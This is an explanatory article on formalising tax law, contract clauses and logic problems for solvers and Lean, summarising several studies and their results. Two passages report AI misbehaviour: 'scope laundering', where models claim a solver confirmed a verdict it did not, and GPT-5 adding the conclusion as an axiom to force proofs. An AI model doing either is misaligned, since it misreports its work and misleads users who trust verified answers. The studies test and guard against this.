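| Direct | GPT-4.1 | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| Direct | o3 | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| Direct | GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| Program | GPT-4.1 | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| Program | o3 | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| Program | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
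| Expert rules | GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| Expert rules | o3 | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
| Expert rules | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

Writing a program helped o3 a great deal. The benefit is less clear for GPT-5, because a third of its attempts produced no answer. 80 percent of the answers it did give were correct, compared with 76 percent when it calculated directly.

Some of the benefit comes from abstaining rather than from logic. The direct method in the table always gives an answer. When Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 calculate each case twice and abstain if the results differed, it got 73 right and 9 wrong, so 89 percent of its answers were correct without a solver. Its mistakes were expensive, though, at an average of $218.64 per case.

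Expert rules produced the most correct answers for all three models. The costs are less reliable, because a few large mistakes dominate them. GPT-5's five abstentions account for $13.50 of its $15.78 average cost, so its nine wrong answers cost only about $228 in total, while GPT-4.1's eight cost about $23,400. The formula also assigns no cost to slightly understating the tax, so a system that tends to do this can look cheap.

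The expert method also had more help than a real service could easily get. Someone had already translated the law and solved the example cases. Holzenberger and colleagues had made the cases about amounts by recombining parts of other cases, so the five examples may resemble the new case more closely than they would resemble a real taxpayer's case.

When a solver calculates the tax, the program is a faithful record of how the system reached the amount. An auditor can read it and find the step that treated Alice as single, but still has to compare the program with the law and with Alice's papers to check whether it is correct.

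### Newer models and altered tax rules

Newer models gain less from the solver. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues repeated the comparison using the expert rules in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026). On questions about amounts, the solver raised GPT-4o's score from 10 to 82 percent but GPT-5.1's only from 82 to 83 percent. On yes-or-no questions, every model they tested did better without the solver. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 95 percent answering directly and 87 percent with the solver.

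The direct scores may partly reflect memorization. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether the models could pick SARA's original wording from a set of paraphrases. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 percent after an adjustment for guessing, so it had very probably seen the cases in training.

The researchers then changed the numbers in the rules and the cases, and scores fell less with the solver than with the direct method. On yes-or-no questions that involve calculation, the average over twelve models fell from 93 to 78 percent with the direct method and from 94 to 92 percent with the solver. On questions about amounts, it fell from 58 to 50 percent with the direct method and from 83 to 80 percent with the solver. But the altered yes-or-no questions included wrong amounts only 1 to 5 percent away from the right ones, which may have made them harder for a model doing its own arithmetic.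 The solver method also used the same expert rules that generated the right answers, so only mistakes in the facts or the question could lower its score.

Models can now write many of the rules too. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Each box on a form becomes a small function. The system runs the code on sample returns, compares every box with the known value and has the model rewrite any function whose output doesn't match.

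The researchers then tested the code on returns that accountants had written and the system had never seen. GPT-6's code got every return right, and its first draft, before any repair, got 95 percent right. When GPT-6 filled in returns itself, with web search, it got 66 percent right. The published percentages are consistent with 40 returns for the code and 50 for the direct answers, so the comparison may not be exact, but that would not explain such a large gap.

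A perfect score on test returns doesn't show that the code is right for everyone. The test returns exercised only 73 percent of the code's branches, the alternative paths for different kinds of taxpayer. Han and colleagues therefore took the functions for 50 boxes from code written by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and tried to prove that each function always gives the same result as a reference version. They succeeded for 43, and six of the other seven contained mistakes by the model. In the remaining case, the reference version was wrong and gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

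A proof of this kind only compares two programs, so it will succeed even if both misread the instructions in the same way. The forms are also easier to translate than the statutes behind them, because officials wrote them for ordinary taxpayers and had already settled many questions of interpretation.

Other laws leave more of those questions open. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) criticizes earlier systems for treating translation checking as a technical problem rather than a legal one. A program can run without errors and still turn a procedural requirement into a condition on a right. For example, a law might give people a right to see their data and require companies to reply within a month. A careless translation could make the right depend on the reply, so that a company that never answered would have no duty to show the data.

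### A contract clause on returning materials

Holzenberger and colleagues edited their tax rules to keep them self-contained. Contracts are not edited this way, and much of what they mean is unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses clauses from confidentiality agreements to study what happens to these unstated assumptions.

Each example pairs a clause *P* with a statement *H*. The statement follows from the clause if "P and not H" is impossible, and contradicts it if "P and H" is impossible. Otherwise, the right label is "neutral". The researchers relabelled 400 examples by this strict standard. Earlier annotators had labelled them by how people would normally interpret the contract. The relabelling changed 89 examples from supported or contradicted to neutral.

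One clause provides that, if requested, either party is "bound to return any and all materials" within some number of days. The statement is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information afterwards. Most readers would probably answer no. In logic, the clause becomes something like this:

IF a party requests its materials AND m is one of them, THEN the other party must return m

This rule doesn't exclude keeping information. The receiving party might return every document but keep its own notes, or nobody might have made a request. To reach a contradiction, a solver would need at least three more assumptions:

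- A party has made a request.
- All the confidential information is in the materials, and copies and notes count as materials.
- A party may not keep what it must return.

Without them the solver returns "neutral", and with them it returns "contradiction".

In the experiment, the model translating this clause added statements about permissions, duties to return things and duties that survive the agreement, none of which the clause supports. Such additions can change the verdict in either direction. For instance, a duty to keep information secret after returning the documents could suggest that the party still has some of that information.

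Better drafting removes the problem. Another clause in the same collection requires the recipient to return all tangible information, including copies, and to confirm that everything held electronically has been destroyed. The researchers labelled the same statement about keeping information as contradicting that clause.

### Why the models outscored the solver

Wang and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In the first, the model judged the statement directly from the text. In the second, it translated the text and the statement into logic and judged from the translation. In the third, a solver ran the translation instead. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

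| Model | Model judges the text | Model judges the logic | Solver runs the logic | No usable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Every model scored higher when it judged the logic on its own than when a solver ran it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to assumptions that the models added and the formal text lacked. Such assumptions can help even under strict labels, because a translation sometimes loses a link that the contract contains, and a model can fill that gap while a solver cannot. In 21.5 percent of all examples, the solver returned "neutral" for DeepSeek's translation although the statement followed from the clause.

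Broken code also explains part of the difference. The solver's score with GPT-OSS rises to about 64 percent when programs that never ran are excluded, almost the same as the model's own score. For Claude, the published numbers conflict. The separate types of error add up to 12.0 percent for the solver and 19.8 percent for the model, which would make the solver more accurate. The evidence that models beat solvers is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

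A more serious fault was that the models' explanations often reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when actually running the solver gave "neutral". The prompt had told the models to reach the verdict by running the solver. Wang and colleagues call this fault "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent when invalid programs are excluded. A lawyer reading such an answer would believe that a solver had confirmed it. Developers can prevent this by running the solver as a separate program and displaying its output directly.

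### Which answer should a lawyer prefer?

A lawyer negotiating the agreement has good reason to prefer "neutral", because it shows that the clause doesn't settle what happens to notes and copies. She can then add a sentence before anyone signs. In a later dispute, the other side will look for such gaps. A model that fills the gap with the likely reading doesn't show her this risk.

However, clients usually want to know what a contract means, and nobody interprets contracts without background assumptions. For example, people assume that a contractual duty doesn't require them to break the law, although few contracts include this. A tool that returned "neutral" whenever someone had left out an obvious assumption would be of little use to a lawyer sorting 600 agreements. Strict labels aren't fully objective either. Two trained annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the examples, mostly about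 whether a statement followed or was neutral.

"Neutral" is the better starting point if the lawyer can also see what is missing. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its verdict. For the clause on returning materials, it might output that keeping information is forbidden if someone has made a request, if notes count as materials and if a duty to return something rules out keeping it. The lawyer would then judge only those three points. Wang and colleagues have not tested this with lawyers, who would also need to work out whether a gap is in the contract or in the translation.

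### Do models bend the translation to get an answer?

A model that writes both the translation and the proof can make any answer provable by choosing convenient axioms, the statements a proof takes as given. Suppose a text states that all contractors have insurance and that Ben has insurance. It doesn't follow that Ben is a contractor. But if the model adds "Ben is a contractor" as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof that he is one, because Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms.

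Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in English. In the one-pass design, the model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof together. In some runs it could choose its answer, and in others the researchers told it to prove the conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false, or else to report failure. A third version of the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a model reporting failure.

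With these demands, the models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases, roughly as they should have. In one of the two problem sets, the conclusion was true in 72 of 203 problems, so a model told to prove it true should, without cheating, fail on the other 131, or 64.5 percent. GPT-5 failed on 65.7 percent, and on 61.7 percent with the hint, which suggests slight pressure rather than widespread cheating.

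The one-pass runs produced 124 proofs of wrong answers. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't reach a wrong answer, so in each of those 95 cases either the judge missed a mistake or the answer key was wrong or open to dispute. The researchers did find eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label. Among the proofs of wrong answers, the judge rated the translation unfaithful in 17 (about 35 percent) when the prompt included the hint and in 12 (16 percent) when it didn't, so the comparison rests on few cases.

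In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and conclusion, then had to prove the conclusion without changing either. This was meant to prevent cheating, but GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of these, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the text in the first.

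In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking medals won in a place to the games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still reported "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". That answer matched the key, so a test of accuracy would count it as a success despite the mistranslation.

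A developer can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the axioms from the two stages and rejecting any proof where they differ. Nothing in DeepSeek-R1's output changes between the stages, so this comparison doesn't reveal its mistake. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating in the one-pass design, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some. In one case, a model translated a design "by Max" as one that Max adores, and the judge missed the error.

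### Checking the translation itself

One way to check a translation without a reference version is to translate it back. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this to rules from two Texas legal codes. A model translates a rule into logic, the logic into English, and that English back into logic. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the faulty step. By a separate measure, rules that failed the test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

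A round trip can miss a mistake in the first translation. If the model translates "no parking except for deliveries" as "no parking", the English version will also be "no parking", and the second translation will match the first. Amazon's checker has several models translate the same text, but this also misses the mistake if they all drop the exception.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid using a language model for the verdict. Their program analyses each sentence with a grammar of English that linguists built by hand, and lists the possible readings. "Every student read a book", for example, has two:

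- For every student there is a book, perhaps a different one each time, that the student read.
- There is one book that every student read.

FOL-Proof turns each reading ψ into logic and compares it with the model's translation φ. A solver looks for a situation in which exactly one of them is true:

¬(φ ↔ ψ)

If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent, and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If the translation matches none of the readings after a complete search, FOL-Proof rejects it. It abstains when the grammar can't handle the sentence or the search is too long, and it separately reports formulas that are not valid logic.

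Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 long sentences paired with formal translations, half of which they had altered to make them wrong. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language model judge accepted 98.8 percent of the right translations but rejected only 49.9 percent of the wrong ones. The language models tested were small, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, so current leading models would probably do better.

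In one test, a reasoning program answered questions about short English texts only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. It answered 25.5 percent of 20,058 questions from the ProofWriter set, all correctly. When it instead accepted the first translation that compiled, it answered 76.5 percent correctly and about 13 percent wrongly. Requiring certification therefore lost almost four right answers for each wrong one it prevented.

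These results come from simple, regular sentences. Clark and Katz also wrote special conversion rules for each problem set, with help from a language model, and tried them out on examples from those sets. A long contract clause can have thousands of possible grammatical analyses, so FOL-Proof would often have to abstain.

Certification also shows only that a reading is grammatically possible. "Some employee is not insured" normally means that at least one employee lacks insurance. But the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence, which gives "no employee is insured", and FOL-Proof certified five translations of this kind. The method also cannot supply an assumption that the text leaves out, such as whether notes count as materials.

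### Why mathematics is easier

In mathematics, experts can usually agree on what the formal statement should be. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In logic, this is one line:

for every n, IF n is even AND n > 2, THEN there are primes p and q with n = p + q

Mathematicians have precise definitions of "even" and "prime", and shared Lean libraries already contain them. The logic problems had no such library, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the models had to write their own definition of every term. Similarly, a word like "materials" in a contract has no ready-made formal definition.

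Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original. If a translator left "n > 2" out of Goldbach's conjecture, the statement would be false, because 2 is even but is not the sum of two primes. Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false, but that proof would have no bearing on the actual conjecture. Experts can, however, check one line much more easily than 10,000 lines of tax code.

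Once people agree on the statement to be proved, a computer can check every step of the proof, as it now does for proofs by AI systems. The check doesn't show how the neural network found the proof, which doesn't matter for a theorem but would matter for a decision to refuse someone a loan.
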